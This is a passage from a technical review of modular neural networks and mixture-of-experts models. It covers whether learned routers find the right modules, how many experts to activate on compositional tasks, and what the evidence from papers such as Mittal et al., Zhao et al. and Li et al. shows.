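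The condition on the student's size was less strict in practice than in the theorem. A student of exactly the teacher's size was hard to train, and a slightly larger one matched the teacher's modules better. For tasks that turned modules on or off, the match got worse once the student had more than about twice as many modules and eight times as many hidden neurons as the teacher. Errors on new combinations rose in the same way.

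Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, did not solve the problem. With 16 times as many modules as the teacher and 16 or 32 times as many hidden neurons, the match was between 0.67 and 0.77 at every penalty strength, including zero. With 32 times as many modules it was between 0.80 and 0.85, so adding modules did not always lower the match. In the linear NTA network, though, a weight penalty had closed the surplus modules.

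For tasks with continuous gate values, a larger student caused no visible harm. The same was true in the grid world with preferences, at the sizes that fitted in memory. This may be because varied proportions rule out shortcuts that fixed sums allow, but Schug and colleagues attribute the difference only to some helpful tendency of training. The number of components in real data is usually unknown, so it matters a good deal whether larger students are safe, and these experiments do not settle that.

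### Steps in a chain of reasoning

Language models also combine operations in sequence when they write out their reasoning. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, published in June 2026, analyses this kind of composition. Its modules are skills (such as substituting one expression into another) and routing patterns (which determine what intermediate result a step uses next) rather than gated parts of a network.

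The theory treats each written solution as the product of a hierarchy of hidden choices among such modules. Under several assumptions, the distribution of solutions provably determines these choices, up to their names. One assumption is that different choices produce different text. For example, after 2(x + 3) = 14, the next line is x + 3 = 7 if the solver divides first and 2x + 6 = 14 if the solver expands first. Another is that only a few choices are valid at each point. For example, a solver adding 8 and 7 must write 5 and carry 1.

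For new combinations, the theory also requires that wherever a new problem brings certain choices together, training has already included a compatible example of that local arrangement. The paper calls such an example a local witness.

This is more demanding than connected support in one respect. In the six-module example, modules always combine by addition, so a chain of shared modules was enough to make 1 and 6 compatible. Reasoning steps have no such general rule, so knowing that a step can follow substitution, for instance, doesn't establish that it can follow a case distinction.

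The paper applies this theory to two stages of training. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate worked solutions. If each problem comes with one standard solution, the same steps always occur together, and the model cannot learn from the examples which steps could be separated. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own solutions and receives a reward when the final answer is correct. The reward can make a useful step more common if the model already takes it occasionally.

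Suppose a model takes a certain step in 10% of its attempts, and succeeds in 60% of the attempts with that step and 20% of those without it. Out of 100 attempts, 6 succeed with the step and 18 without it, so the step appears in 25% of the successful ones. Training on success therefore favours the step, but only if the model already takes it sometimes.

The experiments used 10 routing patterns and 24 functions that transform strings of letters. Models were trained on chains of three functions and then tested on new chains of various lengths. In one test, three models started with the same supervised training, and two of them then received 300 steps of reinforcement learning. The table gives their accuracy on new chains of four functions.

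| Reinforcement learning | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 4.8% |
| On single functions | 14.8% |
| On chains of three functions | 42.6% |

Practice on single functions helped much less than practice on chains. The experimenters also removed eight of the functions from reinforcement learning. Restoring them as isolated tasks did little for accuracy on longer chains, but restoring them within chains recovered much of the lost accuracy. Training a nonlinear hypernetwork on single-module tasks likewise did not prepare it to combine the modules. The cause may be different here, since the experimenters did not examine the order of hidden neurons or any other internal mismatch.

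Reinforcement learning improved accuracy most on combinations that appeared in neither supervised training nor reinforcement learning. In a run that trained on chains of two and three functions, it raised accuracy from 83% to 98% on familiar chains of three and from 22% to 55% on new ones. When supervised training left out four of the functions, accuracy on new chains of three reached only 36%, even though reinforcement learning included all 24. Results were best when the two stages had no combinations in common, and worst when supervised training already contained every combination used in reinforcement learning.

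These results support the claim that models need practice at joining steps, but they do not test the identification theorem directly. A correct answer shows that a model can carry out a new chain, but not that it has recovered separate skills and routing patterns, or where in the network they might be. The string tasks also have exact functions and unambiguous answers, so their parts are much easier to define than those of ordinary reasoning.

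The paper also compares two released models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, on 643 mathematics problems. The second model, which had been trained with reinforcement learning, used a wider variety of two- and three-skill sequences. This is consistent with flexible recombination, but the skills here are labels for steps in the written solutions, and the model may use different computations for two steps with the same label.

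## Whether trained routers find the right modules

The theorem about connected combinations does not show whether training can find the right modules and a router that selects correctly among them. Several groups have tested this on data whose true components they chose.

### One rule per example

Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, trained about 20,000 networks on data generated by simple rules. For each example, a random draw selects one of R rules, and the rule determines how the target depends on the input. In the simplest version, the input contains two random numbers, x₁ and x₂, and rule c gives the target

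y = α_c x₁ + β_c x₂,

where every rule has its own pair of coefficients. The network also receives the label c, so it always knows which rule applies and only has to learn what each rule does.

Two more elaborate versions were for attention networks and recurrent networks. In the attention version, the rule determines which two other tokens each token looks up, what it retrieves from them and how it combines the results. In the recurrent version, the rule determines how a hidden state changes at each step. In both, the rule can differ from one token to the next. Each version came as a regression task and as a classification task, in which the network predicts only whether y is positive or negative.

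Mittal and colleagues compared four types of model with roughly equal numbers of parameters. The three modular types had as many modules as there were rules.

| Model | What sets the gates |
|---|---|
| Monolithic | Nothing; one large network receives the input and the rule label |
| Ordinary modular | Scores that the modules compute from the input and the rule label |
| Rule-only router | A learned function of the rule label alone |
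| True routing | The rule label itself, so that rule 3 opens module 3 and no other |

With enough capacity, a learned router can represent the true routing, and a monolithic network can represent anything the modular ones can. So if true routing gives better results, the other models must be failing to learn a solution they could represent.

### Two ways to fail

Module collapse, which Rosenbaum and colleagues met in their routing networks, leaves some modules idle while others handle several rules. To measure it, Mittal and colleagues take p(m), the average gate of module m over all the data, and calculate

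R/(R − 1) × Σₘ max(0, 1/R − p(m)).

This average collapse score adds up how far the underused modules fall short of an equal share. A second score, 1 − R × minₘ p(m), depends only on the least used module.

A network can also use all its modules equally without any of them specialising. One measure of specialisation is therefore based on mutual information, which is how much the choice of module reveals about the rule. The score is 1 minus this information divided by log R, so 0 means perfect specialisation and 1 means the modules have no relation to the rules. The table shows what the scores would be for four equally common rules and four modules.

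| Gates | Average collapse | Worst collapse | Lack of specialisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One module per rule | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two rules share a module, one module is idle | 0.33 | 1 | 0.25 |
| One module handles every rule | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All gates are ¼ for every rule | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last row shows why counting how often each module is active is a poor way to measure specialisation. Two other scores measure how far the gates are from the nearest one-to-one assignment of modules to rules, and how closely module use follows changes in the rules' frequency.

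### How far learned routers fell short

True routing gave the best result in 61.4% of the experiments that Mittal and colleagues ran. The rule-only router was best in 20.5%, the monolithic network in 10.8% and the ordinary modular network in 7.3%. In a direct comparison, the ordinary modular network beat the monolithic one 59.6% of the time, but in most of those cases a network with better routing did better still.

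The advantage over monolithic networks also varied a lot between settings. The next table gives the share of direct comparisons that the ordinary modular network won, for five of the six settings. The shifted data had inputs with a larger spread and, for attention and recurrent networks, longer sequences.

| Setting | Familiar data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Simple feedforward, classification | 89.6% | 83.2% |
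| Simple feedforward, regression | 76.8% | 100% |
| Attention, classification | 69.6% | 76.4% |
| Attention, regression | 51.6% | 44.4% |
| Recurrent, classification | 54.4% | 53.6% |

With only a few rules, monolithic networks often did as well as modular ones. True routing helped most when there were many rules, up to 32, but learned routers collapsed more and specialised less well as the number of rules grew.

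The rule-only router receives only the rule label, so irrelevant features of the input cannot affect its choice. It collapsed less than the ordinary modular network but specialised only marginally better. Most of the difficulty in finding the right modules therefore remains even when the router receives only the information it needs.

The training loss may be part of the reason. These networks were trained on the error of the blended output, and Jacobs and colleagues had found that training on this error spreads each case over several experts. The rules also came in random order, so the networks lacked the long blocks and fast gates that helped modules specialise in Sandbrink and colleagues' experiments. Mittal and colleagues did not vary these conditions, and they list hard routing as future work.

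Since one rule applies at a time, the ideal router here opens one gate per example or token. The shifted data also contained no new combinations of rules. The study thus tests whether routers find the components, but not whether the modules can be recombined.

### Good modules, wrong route

Ostapenko, Rodríguez and colleagues tested recombination with short calculations in *Attention for Compositional Modularity* (2022). Each input contains two numbers between −1 and 1 and the labels of two operations, such as addition, multiplication or sine. The second operation applies to the result of the first. For example, adding 0.1 and 0.04 and then multiplying the sum by 0.1 gives 0.014. Ten operations give 100 ordered pairs, and the researchers kept ten of these for testing.

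The network has 30 modules and uses one of them at each of two steps. Each module has a learned vector called its signature, and the router opens the module whose signature best matches the input. The loss depends only on the final answer, so the network receives no direct feedback on the intermediate result or on its choice of modules.

Ostapenko and colleagues compared several routers. For one, they specified which part of the input names the operation at each step. That router still had to learn which module to use for each operation, and the modules still had to learn the operations. In further tests, they replaced either the learned modules or the learned route.

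| Test | Modules | Route | Result on new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Learned | Learned from the whole input | Poor |
| Training with the hint | Learned | Learned from the relevant label | Reliably good |
| Perfect modules | Supplied | Learned from the whole input | Better with some routers, but specialisation still imperfect |
| Best path | Learned | Best of all paths, chosen with the answer known | Very small error |

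With 30 modules and two steps, there are 30² = 900 possible paths through the network. When the researchers tried all of them on the new pairs and kept the one with the smallest error, every type of modular network did very well. They concluded that the modules had learned useful operations but the router was choosing the wrong modules.

Ostapenko and colleagues do not say whether the best-path test picks one path for each pair of operations or a new path for each example. A small error is good evidence that the right modules exist if the same path has to work for all examples of a pair. If the path can change from one example to the next, luck could explain much of the result, because the closest of 900 random guesses spread evenly over an interval of length 2 is on average only about 0.001 from the target.

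The other two tests do not have this problem. When the researchers supplied modules that already performed each operation perfectly, only the router with the hint specialised perfectly, so routing is hard even when the modules work. When they trained that router together with its modules, the whole network generalised well. The modules could therefore learn the right operations as long as the router used the right part of the input. These results are good evidence that routing was the main fault.

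In one run, a router that processed the whole input together used its modules about evenly, so it had not collapsed, but its specialisation score was only about 0.25 out of 1. The problem seems to be that it chose modules partly by the numbers in the calculation, which are irrelevant to the choice. A router that matched each part of the input separately scored about 0.92 in a comparable run. Forcing the first type of router to select a single part of the input before choosing a module improved its specialisation considerably.

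Restricting the modules' inputs also reduced collapse. Each module could process only two of the input's parts, normally the two numbers. The restriction likely helped because a module that also receives the operation labels can learn several operations by itself, so using the other modules adds little.

More training data improved specialisation for the router with the hint and the one that matched each part separately, but worsened it for routers that already specialised poorly. Using five operations instead of three improved results on new pairs, but adding more made no clear difference. These findings suggest that data alone does not train a router to ignore irrelevant information.

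If the router is the weak part, a few labelled examples of a new task might be enough to correct it. Ostapenko and colleagues suggest using their networks this way. Schug and colleagues' hypernetworks and the GaTaP method already fit their gates to examples, so, unlike the routers in these tests, they never have to choose modules for a new task without feedback.

### What a module must not receive

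The hint worked because it removed misleading information from the router's input. *On the Specialization of Neural Modules* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2024) proves that such information can also prevent the modules themselves from specialising.

Their simplest example has eight objects, one for each combination of large or small, square or circle, and red or blue. The input gives an object's three features and an identity code unique to that object. The network must output a series of left and right turns, which depend on the features, and an action that is different for every object. It can work out the turns from the features or memorise them for each identity code. Both methods fit the training data, but only the first helps with an object that was not in training.

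A linear module that receives only the three features can learn the turns from any three objects whose feature lists are linearly independent. Three objects chosen at random meet this condition 57% of the time, and four random objects include such a set 91% of the time. To learn the turns from the identity codes, a module must train on all eight objects.

Jarvis and colleagues define a systematic mapping as one that keeps these two kinds of information apart. They prove that a dense linear network, which connects all inputs to all outputs through the same hidden layer, does not learn such a mapping for any dataset in the family they study. Gradient descent learns patterns that link groups of inputs to groups of outputs. The identity codes of the four red objects, taken together, predict redness just as well as the colour feature does. The strongest pattern therefore includes both, and the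 network relies partly on memorised identities.

Failing this strict test does not always mean failing on new objects. Consider a linear network that starts close to zero and trains on N objects whose features are uncorrelated with one another. The features then supply a share of

N/(N + s)

of each turn signal, where s is the strength of the identity codes. For a new object, the identity code has had no training, so only this share remains. With four training objects and s = 1, the network's output is 80% of the correct size and still has the correct sign, so it would make the right turn. With s = 12, the output shrinks to 25%, and a little noise could reverse the turn.

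Modules solve the problem only if the division is exact. Jarvis and colleagues first gave the turns and the special actions separate modules but let both modules receive the whole input. The module for the turns still used the identity codes. The mapping became systematic only when this module received the features alone. If the module also handled any of the special actions, it behaved like a dense network again.

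They also tested the effect in a nonlinear network. Given a picture of three handwritten digits, the network had to name each digit and choose the full three-digit number from 1,000 options. In a single convolutional network, learning the full number interfered with learning the digits. In a network with two separate halves, one for each type of answer, the digit half reached almost zero error on both training and test images. Both halves received the whole picture, so dividing the outputs was enough to prevent the interference in this case.

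The proof that a systematic mapping requires modules covers only these linear networks, these datasets and this form of training. The researchers divided the networks by hand because they were not studying how a router might find the division. An exact division may be hard to find in practice. Jarvis and colleagues point out that a module for detecting red may learn to detect Ferrari logos instead if many of the red things in its training images are Ferraris.

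### How much depends on the start

If nobody specifies how the work is divided among the experts, the router's random starting weights can strongly influence the division. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) shows this with small networks that compress and then reconstruct a list of features. Each expert has fewer internal dimensions than there are features. It can give some features a dimension each, or store more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap, which is called superposition. Overlapping features can interfere with one another when they are present together.

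In one experiment, the networks had 20 features and four experts with five dimensions each, and the router opened one expert per input. Some features counted more than others in the loss. The researchers set the router's starting weights so that each expert initially attracted inputs containing certain features, then checked which features the trained experts represented without overlapping other features.

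| Features assigned to each expert at the start | Features represented alone after training |
|---|---|
| One | Exactly the assigned feature |
| Five, in order of importance | Four of the five for the first expert, none of the assigned features for the others |
| Five, at random | Only the most important of the five |

An expert tended to represent a feature without overlap if the feature was important and the router had sent it to that expert from the start. When all features were equally important, the experts stored them all with some overlap, but the features assigned to an expert overlapped less than the rest.

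Networks usually start with random router weights instead of assigned features. Chaudhari and colleagues trained 100 larger networks with each kind of start, with ten experts per network. After a random start, 461 of the 1,000 experts represented no feature alone, compared with 335 after an assigned start. For experts that represented exactly one feature alone, the router chose the matching expert 67% of the time after a random start when only that feature was present, compared with every time after an assigned start.

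Poor starting weights can also cause collapse. In three networks that had three experts each and differed only in their starting weights, the router used one expert in the first, two in the second and all three in the third. Their losses were 0.08, 0.04 and 0.025 respectively.

Overlap also fell as the number of experts rose when Chaudhari and colleagues divided 20 internal dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts. They attribute this to sparsity, the small share of experts open at once. But this share was 20% to 25% in all three networks, so the comparison mainly shows the effect of having more and smaller experts. Tests with one open expert are better evidence for sparsity, because increasing the total from one to two or three reduced the overlap.

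Less overlap did not mean better reconstruction. An ordinary network with the same total number of parameters had the most overlap but the lowest loss, though the gap narrowed as the number of experts grew. The features in these experiments are also only items to be stored, whereas the components in the teacher-student tests are operations. Most of the analysis covers top-1 routing, where only one expert is open and the inputs that reach it form a single cone-shaped region, so it is clear which features belong to that expert. With several open experts, the region can break up into a union of such cones, and Chaudhari and colleagues warn that their account of specialisation may no longer apply.

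### The case against built-in modules

Since routers often miss the right division, it may be better to train one large network without dividing it into modules in advance, but the evidence is mixed. Monolithic networks matched modular ones when there were few rules. In the tests with pairs of operations, more training data improved even the monolithic network's results on new pairs, though it still did worse on them than every modular network.

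Boopathy, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity*, found a task on which ordinary modules hurt performance. The target is a sum of wave-shaped functions, each of which varies along only one direction of the input. The modular network has the same form, summing the outputs of modules that each receive a low-dimensional projection of the input. It has no router, so all the modules are always active.

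In theory, a network with this structure should need far less data. Boopathy and colleagues model a network as a linear function of its parameters and find that a monolithic network needs exponentially more examples as the number of input dimensions grows. For a modular network, the number need not grow, because each module deals with only a few dimensions. In practice, the modular network needed more examples than the monolithic one to reach the same error, because gradient descent did not find the right directions even though the network had the right structure.

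To fix this, they look for the directions before the main training begins. For any candidate directions, they can calculate how large the weights must be to fit the training data exactly. Wrong directions should make the data harder to fit and so require larger weights. They therefore adjust the directions to minimise the sum of the squared weights, use the result as the modules' starting point and then train the whole network in the usual way.

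With this start, the modular network needed fewer examples than either of the others, and its directions closely matched the true ones. It did nearly as well as a network given the true directions. But the method needs some prior knowledge, because Boopathy and colleagues adapt the calculation to the type of modules in each problem. The network also needed more examples as the number of dimensions grew, which they attribute to the difficulty of training.

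Ordinary modules sometimes do at least as well, even without this method. In a variant of the task, each module depends on the distance between the input and a certain point. The table gives the average test losses over five runs.

| Network | Test loss |
|---|---|
| Monolithic | 1.302 |
| Ordinary modular | 0.555 |
| Modular, with the special start | 0.393 |

The failure on the original task therefore suggests a problem with training, and is weak evidence against modules themselves. It also shows that the problem extends beyond routing, since these networks have no gates to learn but must still learn which part of the input each module should use.

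In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025) give a more direct argument for leaving modules out of the design. They trained an ordinary network with three hidden layers and no built-in modules to compute four unrelated functions, each of a different input. After normal training, the network's connections mixed all the inputs, even though the task did not require it.

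The researchers then added random noise to the neurons during training. Noise of constant strength made no difference. When the noise grew with a neuron's activity, as it does in the brain, the network split into four separate pathways. A penalty without any randomness had the same effect. It adds up

w² |h|^α

over all connections, where h is the activity of a neuron, w is the weight of one of its outgoing connections and α is 1 or 2. The usual penalty on squared weights leaves out the activity, and it did not produce separate pathways.

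A network that mixes its inputs must later cancel the parts that an output does not need. Noise makes the cancellation inexact, so keeping the inputs separate is safer. This is only part of the explanation, because a linear network trained with the same kind of noise did not separate its inputs. The penalty also worked less well with neurons whose activity levels off for large inputs.

In a further test, the task required mixing two of the inputs, either before or after applying the functions. With the penalty, the network mixed them in the first or last layer, as the task required, and kept four separate pathways elsewhere. It therefore found a division that nobody had specified, which many of the learned routers failed to do.

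However, the data needed for the pathways to appear grew exponentially with the number of inputs. To learn that an output does not depend on a certain input, the network needs examples that are close together in every dimension. If this required ten positions along each dimension, four inputs would need about 10,000 examples and six would need a million. A network with the right connections from the start could learn each function separately and would avoid this exponential growth.

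The pathways are also simpler than gated modules. All of them are active for every input, and each contributes to its own output, so the network never has to select among them or reuse one for a different task. Qian and colleagues found that modular networks generalise well to new combinations of inputs, but they built the modules into those networks before training.

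## How many experts to activate on compositional tasks

A top-1 router activates only one expert, so however well it chooses, it cannot add two stored components. A task that needs such a sum requires at least two active experts, but a task with five components doesn't necessarily require five. In *Sparse Mixture-of-Experts for Compositional Generalization*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024) varied the number of components in a task and the number of active experts, and concluded that the best number of active experts grows with the number of components.

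### Puzzles with several rules

Their main test used SRAVEN, a symbolic version of Raven's Progressive Matrices, a well-known intelligence test. Schug and colleagues, who proved the theorem about connected combinations, designed it. Each puzzle is a three-by-three grid of panels, and the network must predict the last panel from the other eight. A panel is a list of numbers, and each position in the list follows its own rule. A puzzle with two rules might look like this:

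| | Panel 1 | Panel 2 | Panel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | (1, 2) | (2, 3) | (3, 5) |
| Row 2 | (4, 1) | (5, 1) | (6, 2) |
| Row 3 | (2, 4) | (3, 2) | ? |

The first number rises by one along each row. The second number in the third panel is the sum of the second numbers in the other two, so the answer is (4, 6). More rules make the lists longer and the puzzle harder. Zhao and colleagues used a pool of eight rules and kept 25% of the possible rule combinations out of training.

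The Transformers in these experiments had eight equally large experts per layer. Only the number of active experts and the difficulty of the puzzles varied between runs. Top-1 routing had the lowest accuracy on new combinations at every difficulty. Top-2 routing was about as accurate as routing to more experts on easy puzzles, but less accurate on harder ones. On puzzles with four or more rules, the best number of active experts roughly matched the number of rules.

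The paper plots these results as curves and doesn't print the accuracies. *In-Context Compositional Learning via Sparse Coding Transformer* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives a sense of scale. It reports that an ordinary four-layer Transformer solved 58.1% of SRAVEN puzzles after training on 40 million of them. A version with HYLA, a form of attention that Schug and colleagues designed to encourage composition, solved 73.2%. Zhao and colleagues found that activating more experts improved accuracy on hard puzzles dramatically with HYLA, but only marginally with standard attention.

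The gaps between routers widened as the number of rules rose, but the scoring may explain part of this, because an answer counts as correct only if every number in the panel is right. Suppose one network gets each number right 95% of the time and another 90%, with independent errors. Their scores differ by 5 points with one rule, 16 with four (81% and 66%) and 23 with eight (66% and 43%), although neither network has become worse at any single rule. The scoring does not explain why the best number of experts would change.

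Zhao and colleagues suggest that each expert specialises in certain rules, but they did not check which experts handled which rules, so a match between the two numbers is only indirect evidence of specialisation. The router chooses experts separately for every token in every layer, so even a top-1 network can apply several experts one after another. Similar trends appeared on the ordinary test puzzles, outside the held-out set, so the extra experts may have made the networks better at the puzzles in general rather than at recombining rules.

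Opening four experts also takes four times as much expert computation as opening one. But if only computation mattered, opening all eight should have been best at every difficulty. The intermediate optimum is therefore the most interesting part of the result, though the differences supporting it are small with standard attention.

### Changing the number after training

The second test used language models that were already trained and the benchmark *Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023). *Skill-Mix* gives a model a random topic and a random set of skills, such as metaphor, red herring and modus ponens (a standard form of logical argument). The model must write a short text on the topic that shows all the skills. With 101 skills and 100 topics, there are about 408 million possible tasks with four skills, so most are unlikely to have a close match in the training data.

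A text earns one point for each required skill it shows, and one each for staying on topic, making sense and keeping to the length limit, which is one sentence fewer than the number of required skills. "Full marks" means every point. The "skill fraction" is the share of the required skills that the text shows, but it counts as zero unless the text earns the other three points.

Zhao and colleagues ran this test on Mixtral-8×7B, which has eight experts per layer and normally activates two. They changed the number of active experts only at inference, without further training, and used GPT-4 as the grader.

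| Active experts | Full marks, two skills | Full marks, four skills | Skill fraction, four skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.35 |
| 2 (as trained) | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0.55 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |

They infer that two experts are too few for four skills, that four or five work best, and that extra experts hurt performance on easy tasks. In the last column, however, a single expert scored higher than two, which does not fit this account well.

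The sample is also very small. The paper's standard errors correspond to five combinations of skills and topic per setting, whereas Yu and colleagues used 100. A score of 0.20 for full marks is therefore one success in five, which is hardly distinguishable from none. The evidence that activating more experts harms performance on easy tasks is stronger. On two-skill tasks, Mixtral succeeded on all five combinations with two experts active, but on only one with four. If the two settings were equally good, a split this uneven would occur about 5% of the time.

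A model can show every required skill and still have a skill fraction of zero. On tasks with three skills, Mixtral with two experts showed all three for every combination, but its skill fraction was zero because it always missed one of the other points, perhaps by writing one sentence too many. With four skills it also failed on the skills measure, so the length limit alone cannot explain that result. Tasks with one skill, which Yu and colleagues did not use, are even harder to interpret because the stated limit would allow no sentences.

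Scores can depend heavily on the grader. With two skills, LLaMA-2-70B-Chat earned full marks on 28% of combinations when GPT-4 graded it and on 90% when it graded itself. Yu and colleagues found GPT-4 the more reliable grader, and human graders disagreed with one another more than their average differed from GPT-4's grades. A general bias for or against Mixtral would matter less here, because the test compares Mixtral with itself.

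The results for DBRX, which has 16 experts and normally activates four, were different. With four skills, its skill fraction was 0.40 with four experts, 0.65 with seven, 0.40 with ten, 0.70 with fourteen and 0.25 with all sixteen. These results are too irregular to identify a best number of experts. Extra experts also did little harm on the easiest tasks. With one skill, DBRX earned full marks on at least four of the five combinations at every setting from four to sixteen experts.

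Neither model was trained with the extra experts active. Suppose the router's four highest shares are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. With two active experts, rescaling gives gates of 0.57 and 0.43. With four, the gates equal the shares, so the first two experts contribute less and the sum includes two outputs that would have been left out during training. This changes the input to every later layer. The Skill-Mix results therefore depend on both how many experts the task needs and how well a model tolerates this change.

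Extra experts can also help on text that has nothing to do with combining skills. *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors* (2025) tested a language model with 256 experts, trained with up to four active. The model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error where lower is better, was 12.61 with four experts, 12.36 with five and 13.41 with twelve. In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) found that doubling the number of active experts in a top-2 model sometimes improved its accuracy on school mathematics in a single attempt, but the original setting was best when the model gave 128 answers and the most frequent one counted.

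One way to reduce the mismatch is to vary the number of active experts during training. Matryoshka MoE, as described in *Smoothing the Top-k Exposure Boundary for Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), does this so that the trained model can run with different numbers of active experts. The paper's own method varies the number around an unchanged average, with the narrower aim of improving models that will activate a fixed number of experts when they run.

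### A trade-off between two errors

Zhao and colleagues also offer a theory of the best number. Let N be the number of different skills in the data, T the total number of experts, k the number open at once, m the number of training examples and d a measure of the router's complexity. Up to constants, they write the total error as

N²/k + √(N k d log(T/k) / m).

The first term is the approximation error, which even the best network of this kind would make. It assumes that every input combines exactly two skills, that the experts divide the N² pairs evenly without overlap, and that all pairs matter equally. The second term is the estimation error, which comes from learning from a limited sample and reflects the many ways a flexible router can fit the training data by chance.

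The paper concludes that the best k is more than one or two experts but fewer than all of them. The formula as written does not support this, because its value is always lowest when every expert is active. When k equals T, the first term is at its smallest and the second is zero, because log(T/k) is zero.

The theorem behind the second term contains k log T instead of k log(T/k), and this version does produce a trade-off. Setting the derivative of N²/k + √(N k d log T / m) to zero gives

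k proportional to N × (m / (d log T))^(1/3).

The best number of active experts then grows in proportion to the number of skills, as the paper claims, and doubles with eight times as much data. But the formula's constants are unknown, so we can't use it to tell whether the best number is 2 or 20.

Even this version is only loosely connected to the experiments. N is the number of skills in the whole dataset, and each input combines two of them. The experiments varied how many rules or skills from a fixed pool a single task combined. The theorem also assumes that training and test examples come from the same distribution, so it does not cover combinations left out of training.

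The first term is also questionable, because it divides the pairs among only the k open experts. Different inputs open different experts, so all T experts can help store the pairs. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) proves that a top-k mixture with enough experts in total can approximate any continuous function within fixed bounds, even when each expert outputs only a constant. The approximation error can therefore shrink while k stays the same.

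The best number of active experts can grow with the amount of data even when the task is not compositional. In *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026), it grows roughly as n^(b/(2β + b)), where n is the amount of data, b is the dimension of the data and β is the smoothness of the target function. If b = 2β, four times as much data doubles the best number. In this theory, activating more experts reduces the approximation error because it adds active parameters, whether or not the task has separate components.

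### More experts or more computation

Researchers can separate the two effects by making the experts smaller as they activate more of them. Li, Rothermel and colleagues (2026) did this in *Slicing and Dicing*, in more than 2,000 training runs with language models of up to 6.6 billion parameters. A model could activate one full-size expert, two half-size experts, four quarter-size experts and so on, with the same computation per token.

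Top-1 routing still did worse than expected. For a fixed total number of experts, larger experts generally improved text prediction. The exception was the step from two active half-size experts to one active full-size expert, which made prediction worse even though it doubled the total size of the experts. Li and colleagues suggest that this happens because, when a token activates only one expert during training, its gradient adjusts the router's weights for that expert alone, so the router may not learn to compare experts properly. If so, top-1 routing has this weakness whether or not the task is compositional.

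The best number of open experts also depended on the size of the model:

| Active parameters | Best number of active experts |
|---|---|
| 50 million | 2 to 4 |
| 110 million | 4 to 8 |
| 300 million | 8 or more |

For the two smaller sizes, the best number of active experts moved to the lower end of the range when the pool of experts was large. Harder tasks cannot explain these differences, because all the models predicted the same kinds of text. Li and colleagues also reject an earlier estimate that about seven active experts is best at every scale.

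Activating several modules did not help by itself. When Li and colleagues split an ordinary layer into two, four or eight parts and kept them all active, prediction got worse. The benefit of small experts seems to come from choosing among a larger pool rather than from adding several outputs.

How well a model predicts text may be a poor guide to how well it performs compositional tasks. Nakamura and colleagues trained models with 8 to 256 experts per layer, of which 2 to 16 were active. With the number of active experts fixed, adding more experts kept improving text prediction but eventually reduced accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Among models that predicted their training text equally well, those with more active experts solved more of these problems.

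The models with more open experts also did more computation, because the experts did not shrink as more were opened. The improvement in reasoning therefore does not by itself show that reasoning needs more co-active experts. When Nakamura and colleagues held the number of active parameters constant, changing the number of open experts had a negligible effect. They attribute the improvement to computation. Their models always opened at least two experts, so this finding is compatible with the weakness of top-1 routing.

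Outside language, however, one comparison found that activating more experts worked better. *Towards Generalization-Oriented Models for Vehicle Routing Problems with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) studies networks that plan delivery routes. It compares a design that activates three small experts with one that activates a single expert of twice the width. Both designs also have a shared expert that is always active, which brings the total width to 512 in each case. The three-expert design did better at every pool size tested. The paper attributes this to the larger number of possible combinations, which is 56 against 8 for a pool of eight. Since the alternative had only one routed expert, the result may again reflect the weakness of top-1 routing, and it does not show that the best number of active experts follows the number of components.

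### What sparse routing does not save

Ghosh, Nguyen and Rinaldo (2026) prove in *Sparsity Saves Compute, Not Samples* that, in the worst case, a network that activates fewer experts does not need less training data, even though it uses fewer parameters for each prediction. Their result is an oracle inequality, which compares a trained network with the best network of the same form.

For T experts with e parameters each and a router with r parameters, their bound on the estimation error is, ignoring logarithms,

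(T e + r) / n,

where n is the number of examples and the error is squared. The same bound holds if all experts are open. Top-k routing adds a cost for learning which experts to choose, but with a linear softmax router this cost is no larger in order than the router's own term. The number of open experts therefore has little influence on the bound.

The total number of experts matters because different inputs activate different experts, and each expert has to learn from the examples it receives. Eight experts with 1,000 parameters each have 8,000 parameters to learn, whether an input activates one of them or all eight. For linear experts, Ghosh and colleagues prove that no training method can avoid this dependence on the total in the worst case.

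The theorem of Zhao and colleagues includes the complexity of only one expert. One step of their proof replaces input-dependent gates with fixed weights, which leaves out the case where every expert must fit its own part of the data. The lower bound of Ghosh and colleagues is based on that case.

Limited data is therefore a weaker reason to keep k small than the original trade-off suggests. However, the oracle inequality does not identify a better k, because it does not determine how well the best possible network performs. It also assumes that the search finds the network that best fits the training data, and it gives no guarantee for new combinations.

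### Letting the number vary

If tasks differ in how many experts they need, the router could choose the number for each token. *GeMoE* (2026) distinguishes two common designs. Threshold methods open an expert if it passes a test. The ReLU gates of Wang and colleagues work this way, and so does top-p routing. Top-p routing opens experts from the largest share down until the total reaches a threshold p. With p = 0.7, shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 open one expert, while shares of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25 open two.

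The other design adds pseudo-experts that require almost no computation. The router still selects a fixed number of experts, but some of them may be pseudo-experts. In AdaMoE these output zero, while in LongCat-Flash, a language model described in *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), they return their input unchanged.

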